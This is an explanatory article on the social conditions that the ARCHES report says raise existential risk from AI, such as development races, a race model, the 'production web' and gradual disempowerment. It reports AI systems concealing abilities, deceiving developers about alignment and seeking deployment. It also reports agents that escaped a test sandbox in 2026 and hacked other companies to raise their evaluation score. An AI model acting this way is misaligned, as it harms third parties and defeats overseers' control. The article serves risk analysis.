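# The Tier 2 hazards of the ARCHES report: social conditions that raise existential risk from AI

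## The ARCHES report and its two tiers of risk

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) is a long 2020 report on how artificial intelligence might cause human extinction and what technical research might help prevent it. Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, wrote it with David Krueger, a machine learning researcher. Most of the report describes twenty-nine research directions, but it first sorts the dangers into two tiers. Tier 1 holds five ways in which an AI that humanity cannot survive might come into use. Tier 2 holds four social conditions that make this more likely: unsafe races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and impaired discussion of the risk itself.

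A Tier 1 event could lead directly to extinction, while a Tier 2 condition could do so by leading to a Tier 1 event. For example, a race between two companies kills nobody by itself, but the companies might deploy something dangerous as a result. Concern about Tier 2 as an extinction risk therefore depends on the definitions and arguments behind Tier 1.

### Purpose and scope

CHAI announced Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (*ARCHES*) on 30 May 2020. Critch and Krueger wrote it mainly for AI developers, to explore how they might steer their research with human survival in mind. Critch has said that he also wanted to show how many different kinds of AI research bear on extinction and to introduce the concept of prepotence, discussed below.

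Critch also objected to the term "AI safety". *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post by jbkjr (2020), quotes his explanation from a podcast. By his account, bad outcomes from AI were once hard to discuss at all, so people who feared extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism. By 2020 this usage was leading to absurd claims, and Critch had heard several people say that the navigation of self-driving cars was not really AI safety. ARCHES therefore uses the term "existential safety" to mean only preventing human extinction.

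Critch and Krueger deliberately limit "existential risk" to human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularize the term, also applies it to futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. Critch prefers the narrow meaning because people have much less to argue about over what extinction is than over which futures are as bad. The other disasters are called "societal-scale risks". Critch and Krueger also leave out new weapons that AI might help people invent.

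A drawback of this definition is that a future of permanent misery counts as existentially safe as long as some people survive. This matters a good deal for Tier 2, because mass displacement or enfeeblement would be a calamity for many people who lived through it. ARCHES counts these conditions as existential hazards only to the extent that they make human extinction more likely.

As jbkjr quotes it, ARCHES held that AI technologies then in deployment posed no existential risk, though the problems they raised could become relevant to it later. That judgement was about the systems of 2020, and later systems need a fresh assessment.

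### Prepotent AI and misaligned prepotent AI

An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions. First, the change would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. Altering the form of the change does not count as stopping it.

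The first condition alone roughly matches what the grant-maker Open Philanthropy called "transformative AI". The second adds the loss of control.

Neither condition is defined in terms of intelligence. Critch and Krueger think an AI could be unstoppable while falling far short of Bostrom's "superintelligence", an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They name three abilities that might be enough. An AI might outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research and industry. It might copy itself and consume resources too fast for anyone to intervene, much as a virus can destroy an animal without being smarter than it. Or it might be persuasive enough to get nations to hand over their resources.

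CHAI describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive earlier. Prepotence requires less breadth of ability, but a prepotent system must still have very large effects, and a single machine about as capable as one person would not come close to qualifying.

ARCHES also defines "AI system" broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether they cooperate or compete and regardless of who built them. A network of companies run by software could therefore be prepotent as a whole even if each company on its own were easy to shut down.

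Researchers usually call an AI aligned when it behaves in accordance with the values of some person or group, but with eight billion people it is far from obvious whose values those should be. Critch and Krueger avoid this question by defining misalignment in terms of human survival. A *misaligned prepotent AI*, or MPAI, is one whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. This definition is clear but odd, since an AI that served a tiny clique and impoverished everybody else would not count as misaligned.

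The definition also excludes slower extinctions that humanity could prevent at every point but never does. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this category and set it aside. Readers who worry mostly about gradual decline may find it the most interesting case.

An *MPAI deployment event* is the moment when someone deploys an MPAI, or when an AI already in use becomes one. An MPAI can therefore arise without anyone deciding to deploy one. A system might start out transformative while people can still reverse its effects, then become prepotent, so that people can at most channel those effects, and only later become an MPAI, after which nobody can prevent extinction.

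### The human fragility argument

A prepotent AI changes the Earth on a global scale, and nobody can halt the change. Such an AI is likely to be deadly to humans, who need oxygen, drinkable water, digestible food, and fairly narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines do not need these conditions, and already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. Many global changes, if they continued for long enough, would breach at least one of the limits on human life. Any particular path to extinction is unlikely, but there are a great many, and one is enough. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, where nobody would expect to be able to breathe.

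ARCHES calls this the human fragility argument. It applies to a prepotent AI that people deploy without any effort to make it safe. More and better coordinated effort would lower the risk, though nobody can say by how much without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity as a whole alive. ARCHES cites both the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail catastrophically, and other scholars who have studied organizations that ran hazardous systems for decades without incident.

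Within weeks, Rohin Shah objected to the fragility argument in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, saying that keeping humans alive might be easy for a generally intelligent AI. People make enormous changes to the environment, yet could preserve the habitats of deer without much trouble if they chose to. Likewise, a capable AI would have the knowledge and control to keep humans around "if it wants", so the outcome depends on what kind of AI people build. Shah expects things to go fine if they build systems that try to do what humanity wants. But if they build many systems that serve different users, and those users are in conflict, he thinks the combined result looks more like a random draw, which makes extinction a more plausible default.

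This is a good objection, and ARCHES had already partly conceded it by describing survivability as a statistical question about which prepotent systems people are likely to produce, where the answer depends on how much work goes into safety. The comparison with an arbitrary planet holds only to the extent that the builders' choices are close to random with respect to human survival. That assumption seems wrong for one careful team with working methods of alignment, but much more plausible for a crowd of competing systems that nobody designed as a whole.

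Critch thinks existential risk will most likely come from the side effects of many AIs and many stakeholders in competition, according to the notes to the podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Critch reasons that a company cannot sell an AI that ignores its customer, so it has a strong incentive to fix that problem, whereas no one is responsible for the combined effect of everyone's AIs.

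Shah disagreed in a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, arguing that governments, regulators and national security agencies already try to manage such problems, especially any that could cause extinction. Shah estimated a chance of about 10% that AIs that fail to do what their users intend would cause an existential catastrophe, absent extra work by people concerned with the long-term future. Shah was inclined to treat the dangers of many interacting systems as similar in size. Krueger then disagreed with Critch, a coauthor, arguing that commercial incentives would not solve even the problem of one AI and one user well enough or soon enough. In the same exchange, Shah granted that almost all the arguments for optimism depend on there being no huge, sudden jump in capability.

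In 2020 even the report's two authors, Critch and Krueger, disagreed about where most of the risk lay. Tier 2 matters on both views. Social conditions are close to the central problem on Critch's view, and on Krueger's they also determine how much time and care developers spend on the technical problem.

### The five Tier 1 events

Critch and Krueger classify any MPAI deployment event by asking a series of questions about its developers in a fixed order. The first "yes" determines the event's category.

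If no single team was mainly responsible, the event counts as uncoordinated development. Suppose one group runs a powerful AI that manages machine learning projects online and lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an open-source algorithm that supplies it. The first group's system finds the algorithm, adopts it and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent AI on its own. Some people in both groups might have foreseen the combination but continued because their own incentives favored it, roughly as countries do with carbon emissions.

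Unrecognized prepotence occurs when one team is responsible for a system and fails to recognize that the system is or will become prepotent. The system may become prepotent after release, or it may already be prepotent before release, but the developers skip the assessment or get it wrong. Training might favor systems that conceal abilities humans would find alarming. A team that underestimates its system's power will have designed its safety measures for a weaker system, so unrecognized prepotence will often come with unrecognized misalignment.

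Developers may know that their AI is prepotent but miss that it is misaligned. In this case, they suspect that it will change the world permanently, intend the change to be good, and overestimate how well they have aligned it. The system might also deceive them about its alignment.

Involuntary deployment occurs when the team recognizes both dangers but the system is deployed without its permission. Someone on the team may release the system by mistake, or hackers or soldiers may steal it. The AI may develop the goal of being deployed and find a way to achieve it. A system already in use may also become an MPAI through interactions its developers failed to control.

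Involuntary deployment can also happen when humanity becomes less able to control or survive an existing system, for instance after a destructive war. Prepotence is a relation between an AI and the humans who might oppose it, so a system that nobody feared can become prepotent without any change to its code if those humans are weakened enough.

The remaining cases are *voluntary deployment*, in which the developers know what they have and permit its use. They may not care whether humanity survives. They may be a military or terrorist group that mistakenly hopes to control the system and threaten its enemies with it. Or they may have been persuaded by a morally confusing argument, possibly one that an AI produced.

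The last category covers everything left over, so the list is exhaustive, and each event belongs to exactly one category. If thieves steal and deploy an AI whose makers never realized how powerful it was, that counts as unrecognized prepotence, because the question of whether the makers recognized its power comes earlier. The Tier 2 list has no such structure, and Critch and Krueger say that it is incomplete. Anyone could add a fifth condition, such as great-power war, without contradicting them.

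### How the second tier feeds the first

For three of the four conditions the authors name the Tier 1 events that would become likelier.

| Tier 2 condition | Tier 1 events it raises, according to Critch and Krueger |
|---|---|
| Unsafe development races | All five; voluntary deployment if one of the racers is a military or terrorist group |
| Economic displacement | Uncoordinated development |
| Human enfeeblement | The first four: uncoordinated development, unrecognized prepotence, unrecognized misalignment, involuntary deployment |
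| Impaired discussion of the risk | None named |

The table lists only the links that ARCHES spells out, and there are probably others. It shows no link between enfeeblement and voluntary deployment, yet people with weaker judgement would presumably be easier to talk into a terrible decision. It shows no links for impaired discussion, but a team could plausibly miss the danger in its own system because nobody felt able to raise it. One condition can also lead to another. Critch and Krueger suggest that AI systems that beat humans on speed, decision quality or how easily others can verify their reasoning could displace people economically, and that enfeeblement could follow.

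A numerical example, with invented figures, can illustrate what it means for a condition to "raise" a Tier 1 risk. Suppose that each of the five types has a 1% chance of being how the century's first MPAI deployment event comes about. A world could in principle see several such events, but the example counts only the first because the rest would hardly matter after it. The first event can belong to only one type, so the probabilities add up to 5%.

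Now suppose that a social condition doubles two of the five risks, from 1% to 2% each. The other three stay at 1%, so the total rises from 5% to 7%.

If the condition has, say, a 50% chance of arising, the overall risk is the average of 5% and 7%, which is 6%. The 50% only determines how much weight each figure gets. A social condition's contribution to extinction risk also depends on how much it affects the Tier 1 events, so an unlikely condition with a large effect can contribute more than a certain one with a small effect. In this example, preventing the condition entirely would still leave a risk of 5%.

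## Unsafe development races

Races are the only Tier 2 condition that ARCHES links to all five types of Tier 1 event. In its argument for the link, two teams compete to build powerful AI, and each hopes to gain wealth or power by deploying the more successful system. Both may know how hard it is to make such a system compatible with human survival. But researchers working on safety are not advancing capability, so each team has a reason to move people and money from safety to capability. Critch and Krueger consider a race unsafe when competition leads the teams to take risks that would be irresponsible from society's point of view.

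A hurried team has less time to find out how much its system can do, which makes unrecognized prepotence more likely, and less time to check how the system would use those capabilities, which makes misalignment easier to miss. Rivals also have little reason to tell each other what they are building, so nobody is well placed to notice when two products are dangerous in combination. Critch and Krueger do not state these steps explicitly. They cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence and a mathematical model he co-wrote.

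According to ARCHES, a development race makes involuntary deployment more likely because security against theft and accidental release is hard to build in a hurry. The risk of voluntary deployment depends on who is racing. A military or terrorist group that expects to lose might deploy its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the mathematical model, in which *n* teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster.

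The maximum skill, μ, sets how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, but skill can be worth up to ten, so dropping them will rarely change who wins. If μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on how many precautions each team drops.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins and has no reason to hurry. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

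Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. (A laboratory could be in this position if it knew its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is.) Both start with a safety level of 0.9. A team that cuts to 0.89 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.9 more to it than losing, so the cut gains it about 0.009. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut.

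The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where the gain from a further cut equals the loss. The chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 50%, and each team is still as likely to win as it was at the start. In general, the equilibrium level of safety in this version is μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Disaster is more likely when each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Weaker teams then cut safety the most. With the same numbers, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

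If all capabilities are public, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by dropping to just under 0.2. At maximum enmity, the rival prefers a 20% chance of success to losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3. The average lead is one-third, so the chance of disaster is again two-thirds.

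The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for a few different races:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

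Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger, as does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

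It is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the parameter values, and knowing everyone's is relatively safe when enmity between teams is low.

### What drives the results

Nobody knows how to measure μ or *e* for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. It is more useful to ask which conclusions would still hold in a more realistic model.

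The race model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that each gain in safety requires an equal loss of speed. But some precautions also improve the product. Critch expects companies to fix an AI that ignores its customers, because otherwise nobody would buy it. Teams will do that work whether or not they are racing. The model applies to precautions that protect everybody but that no customer pays for.

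In the model, only one team wins, and the losers get nothing except whatever satisfaction they take in a rival's success. A company that comes second in a normal market can still make plenty of money, so it should be less desperate to win. The model therefore fits best if the first team to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage over all the others.

Teams in the model also choose once, with no accidents to learn from, no regulator and no way to make a deal. They know exactly how much risk they are running. Real teams could do worse than those in the model if they are overconfident, or better if a near miss frightens them. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. They also mention that coordinated teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium.

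So the direction of the effect seems fairly robust, at least where safety slows a team down and winning is worth a lot, but its size could be almost anything.

In all three versions of the model, the most capable team wins, and the same team would have won if everyone had taken full precautions. A safety rule that bound every team could therefore remove the danger without changing who wins. This should make the rule easier to accept, provided the teams believe it binds everyone.

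### Sharing control

Critch and Krueger propose making it less important to come first. If several companies or governments can steer one AI system together, none of them has to build its own to have a say. These partners would exchange information, commitments or both. Developers could help by designing systems that take in the beliefs and values of many users.

In the model's terms, a partner who keeps some control over the winning system has less to fear from losing, so enmity falls. A full merger also reduces the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and shared discoveries for much the same reasons.

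Shared control could also prevent some bad gambles. One group might accept a risk to the whole world to advance its own political agenda, but its partners would bear that risk without sharing the agenda. Critch and Krueger suggest giving each member of a diverse governing committee the authority to start a shutdown.

A team that expects to win the race gives up more than it gains by sharing control with competitors. Teams that expect to lose will be more willing to share, but a partnership without the leading team does little to address the risk from that team. Critch and Krueger warn that shared control may also be hard to reconcile with the letter and spirit of antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from gaining too much power by working together. They also worry about groupthink, one institution's failure bringing down its partners, and committees in which everyone assumes that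 somebody else is handling a well-known danger.

Partnerships can also break up. Former partners would then know a great deal about each other's capabilities, which, judging by the model, is a bad way to start a race. Armstrong and colleagues raise a similar problem with splitting up a large team, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew.

### Do races have to go to the bottom?

Hunt, who studied AI in the aviation industry, published an objection in the same year as ARCHES. According to Critch's summary in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Hunt argued that races to the top and to the middle also have historical precedent, and that competition probably works differently in different industries. In a 2020 article for Fortune, Hunt was worried about delay rather than haste, warning that without more resources for regulators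 and leadership from the White House, AI standards for industries like aviation could take years or even decades to arrive, and adoption could slow down badly in the meantime.

Hunt's case counts against the view that competition always erodes safety. An aircraft manufacturer waits for standards because it cannot sell what the regulator will not approve, so it gains nothing by skipping the precautions. The teams in the model face no such binding rule. Hunt's case shows that institutions can change the race, but it is reassuring about AI only to the extent that AI has such institutions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalents for AI (mandatory standards, enforcement and liability) as "nascent or absent".

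Critch accepts that industries differ but still treats the race to the bottom as a process that no single company controls. A company that keeps its standards falls behind while the others continue. On this view, one conscientious laboratory cannot end a race by setting an example unless it can also get its standards written into rules or expected by customers.

Talk of an arms race can itself do harm. Enmity depends partly on attitude, and leaders who keep hearing that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe will accept more risk to prevent it.

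*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives examples of competitive pressure working against safety. In the 1960s, Ford was losing ground to imported cars. It planned a new model in only 25 months and delivered the Pinto ahead of schedule, with a dangerously placed fuel tank. In early 2023, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. These are anecdotes, and the email is better evidence of attitudes than of what engineers then left out. The Pinto is still a useful counterexample to aviation, since carmakers also have customers who care about their own safety.

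Hendrycks and colleagues list the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, organizational failures and rogue AIs. They do not rank the four, but they describe how a race could make the others worse. For example, a company in a hurry might spend less on information security, and a malicious group could then get hold of its system after someone leaks it. Similarly, the Tier 2 conditions in ARCHES make its Tier 1 hazards more likely.

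They also show how military competition could make a terrible gamble look sensible. Suppose a country's leaders see a 10% chance of human extinction if they automate their weapons and a 99% chance of losing a war if they do not. If they consider defeat as bad as extinction, they will automate. This corresponds to an enmity of 1 in the model, which seems more plausible between countries at war than between software companies.

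### How experts rate the danger

Saeri and colleagues produced a ranking using a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 participants completed all three. They rated 24 risks, but each judged severity only for risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

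"Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race in ways that make unsafe releases more likely, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity if organizations and governments carried on as usual. It tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). They put the chance at 7% if organizations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

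That drop of about ten points was among the largest in the study. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and participants were not told which policies to imagine, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that races are unusually easy to control.

Extinction is also a much higher threshold than the survey used. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, among other thresholds, and a bad enough cyberattack could meet the financial one. Many participants specialized in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. A race is also hard to compare with a risk like a cyberattack because it does its damage through other risks on the same list, so some of the same imagined disasters probably appear under both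 headings.

The study is decent evidence that people who work on these problems take racing as seriously as almost any other, but it provides little evidence about how likely a race is to end in extinction.

### The race in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They got onto the internet and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise their score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. Altman later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden against the new capabilities.

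The escape resembles involuntary deployment on a smaller scale, though the system was nowhere near prepotent. Haste was not necessarily to blame, because a laboratory under no pressure could also have misjudged its containment measures.

The pause is harder to reconcile with the model, in which no team slows down on its own. But OpenAI had just publicly lost control of its agents, and any company has selfish reasons to stop work after that. A better test of the model would be a case where a laboratory gave up its lead because of a danger that would harm only outsiders.

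A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories within days, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not promise to slow down, and Nolan (2026) described the tools as being for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary".

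The letter's reasoning is almost exactly the model's. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* explains that no company or country can easily slow its progress alone, because competitors would race ahead. Any slowdown therefore has to be collective, and everyone needs a way to verify that the others are keeping to it. OpenAI took a similar position in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI expects that AI may at some point speed up its own development so much that the world will need to pace it, and hopes to help build the tools to do so with other laboratories and the US government.

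The letter is good evidence that people in the race feel trapped by it. The signatories know the pressure from the inside, and many of them have a financial interest in going fast, which makes their request more credible. The letter is weaker evidence that they would stop if given a way to, because "we cannot slow down alone" is convenient for a company to believe, since it justifies carrying on.

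Involving governments might ease the antitrust problem, because a public rule differs from a private deal between competitors to hold back their products. Verification is harder, because inspectors who check that a laboratory is keeping to an agreed pace will probably learn how capable its systems are, and if that leaks, rivals learn how close they are to the lead. In the model, this knowledge is most dangerous between bitter enemies who remain free to cut corners. Inspections would therefore have to reveal enough to make the limits enforceable without revealing the details of each laboratory's progress to its rivals.

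## Economic displacement and the loss of human leverage

Economic displacement could end as badly as a race in which developers cut corners, even if every company behaved sensibly by its own standards, because the danger lies in the companies' combined effect. Critch and Krueger describe a world in which AI systems have displaced most people from the economy, leaving them no power to bid for humanity's survival.

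### From unemployment to extinction

The argument takes up only a few paragraphs of ARCHES. It has five steps:

1. AI systems gradually replace human workers, until machines do most of the trading and consuming.
2. Companies that run without people outcompete human institutions and trade with one another. Idealists might found the first ones to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Others move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials.
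3. Some combination of these companies becomes able to sustain and expand itself with no human workers or customers. It is now a machine economy.
4. People lose their leverage over the machine economy, because it needs nothing that they could sell or withhold. If they cannot stop it in any other way, it is prepotent.
5. The machine economy uses up resources or emits waste until humans can no longer survive.

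Critch and Krueger do not consider unemployment alone a danger to the species. They say many people would find an economy run mostly by and for machines bleak, but it is "not yet a global threat to human survival". Mass unemployment could be a disaster for the people it affects without ever leading to step 3.

Critch and Krueger credit the idea that machines could take control in this way to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. Step 5 is only as strong as the human fragility argument it relies on. They also allow for an exception, in which the leading companies coordinate to give people something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

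The fourth step is the weakest. Pensioners do no paid work, but they have savings and votes, and politicians give them a good deal of attention. People without jobs would still have leverage if they owned the automated companies or could elect a government to tax those companies. ARCHES does not explain how people would lose these other kinds of power, and much of the later debate is about whether they would.

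The argument also makes the two tiers harder to separate, because Critch and Krueger classify the take-off of a self-sustaining machine economy as a Tier 1 risk, uncoordinated development. It is probably clearest to treat the first two steps as the social condition and the formation of an unstoppable machine economy as the event. Critch and Krueger want to prevent that event with coordination mechanisms that keep both humans and human-aligned AI systems economically relevant.

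### The production web

In 2021 Critch turned the argument into a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which cites ARCHES. In the first story, companies buy software that recommends management decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their job. Companies that are slower to automate fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

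Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch then changes the details, but everybody dies in every version. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, governments demand better reporting, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or fall behind. In a much faster version, automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories early in their second year.

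Critch calls this kind of pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it tends to continue when someone interferes with one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up, and the people at the front can swap places with those at the back.

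Competition keeps the production web moving in the same direction by eliminating slower producers, including humans. If a regulator closes one company, another can take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each AI system care about human survival.

The stories show that the order of events need not matter, but they can't show that competition is strong enough to produce the ending, because Critch chose it. One reviewer of the post complained that it assumes a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may object to the change.

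Critch retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which sorts all societal-scale harms from AI, not just extinction, using a decision tree much like the one for Tier 1. Its first three categories are harm for which no one group is accountable, AI with a bigger effect than its creators expected, and AI with a worse effect than they expected. These correspond to Tier 1's uncoordinated development, unrecognized prepotence and unrecognized misalignment. The other three are willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization, which roughly divide up voluntary deployment. Involuntary deployment has no category of its own in *TASRA*.

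*TASRA* also has no second tier. The production web falls under harm for which no one is accountable, so displacement appears there as a direct route to catastrophe. Critch and Russell analyze it in four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it helps its users.
2. Institutions gradually hand control to AI systems because of competition. Automation makes them faster internally, and they can close deals faster with other automated companies.
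3. People fail to agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the companies form a closed loop, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

In the third step, the catastrophe explicitly requires a political failure as well as an economic change, a point ARCHES mostly leaves out. In this version, people may still be able to shut the production web down at the end, though doing so would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine. If so, the web is not prepotent by the ARCHES definition, because people could stop it if they all agreed to. The scenario looks more like the slow, preventable extinctions that Critch and Krueger set aside in 2020.

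### Would the companies still serve their owners?

In the comments on the 2021 post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders do so badly. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate everything and trade at full speed, but it would use the proceeds for their benefit. If oxygen ran short, for example, it would work on supplying oxygen. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, similarly objected that the systems in the stories were failing their own users. On this view, the production web is an ordinary alignment failure that happens in many companies at once.

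Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it still does what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board stops holding them, though it wishes other boards would not do the same. The software follows instructions, but the company drifts away from what the board values. Critch also warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "perfectly aligned". A system with a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right has practically no chance of getting a million independent decisions all right.

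Christiano argued that a system that keeps its board happy while knowingly taking actions that lead to the board's death is a central example of misalignment, not a borderline case. This part of the dispute is partly about how to define misalignment, but also about how much of a competitive disadvantage a company would face if it kept serving people.

Christiano thought that spending some income on living well would cost a group very little. Suppose that most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third.) Even after losing half its share, the group would be 5,000 times richer than at the start.

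Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He worried about an earlier period, when ruthless companies might grow in steps too small to alarm a regulator and then cooperate with each other. Christiano asked why American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate with each other better than the United States and China do. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money. Critch answered that highly automated companies would be better at making deals, but that doesn't explain why the benefits would stop reaching their owners. Christiano's argument is stronger, provided that the owners' AI systems actually serve them.

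Krueger doubted that they would, because he did not trust commercial incentives to solve that problem. If he is right, the production web becomes more plausible, though for a reason Critch had played down. Companies would deploy systems that seemed to work, and competition would discourage them from checking. Shah thought the story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. That seems right, so evidence of progress on either problem should lower one's estimate of the risk.

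Governments are the remaining defense. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, pointed out in the comments that a few powers control much of the world's output. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced roughly 40%. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would learn that they were about to die and could force a slowdown. Shulman acknowledged that this might fail if small companies or countries caught up with the great powers before those powers acted.

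Shah also expected governance to restrain such failures, noting that existing institutions provide roads and water and have so far avoided nuclear war. Krueger replied that the same institutions were failing on climate change, and Shah granted that this counted against his position. Climate change is a good comparison for a slow harm whose causes are profitable and widely shared, but a worse one for a danger that would clearly kill the leaders themselves within a few years. The production web is most dangerous if it looks like a slow harm until it is too late for leaders to treat it as a threat to their own lives.

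Critch remained more worried than Shulman. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance on a takeover by a single power.

### When governments no longer need their citizens

The defense that governments would step in assumes that they will keep caring about their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) questions this assumption and extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state. Krueger co-authored the paper, which cites both ARCHES and *TASRA*. People influence all three domains through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these domains need human participation to function. AI that replaces human labor and thinking could weaken both kinds of influence, even if its abilities improve only gradually.

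Another co-author, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, explained the political part in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that Western states came to treat their citizens well because they needed them as workers and soldiers. Governments can tolerate protest when most people have to be at work the next day. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing to do but agitate for a larger share of the machines' output, governments would restrict their freedoms and would no longer need them to move around freely for work.

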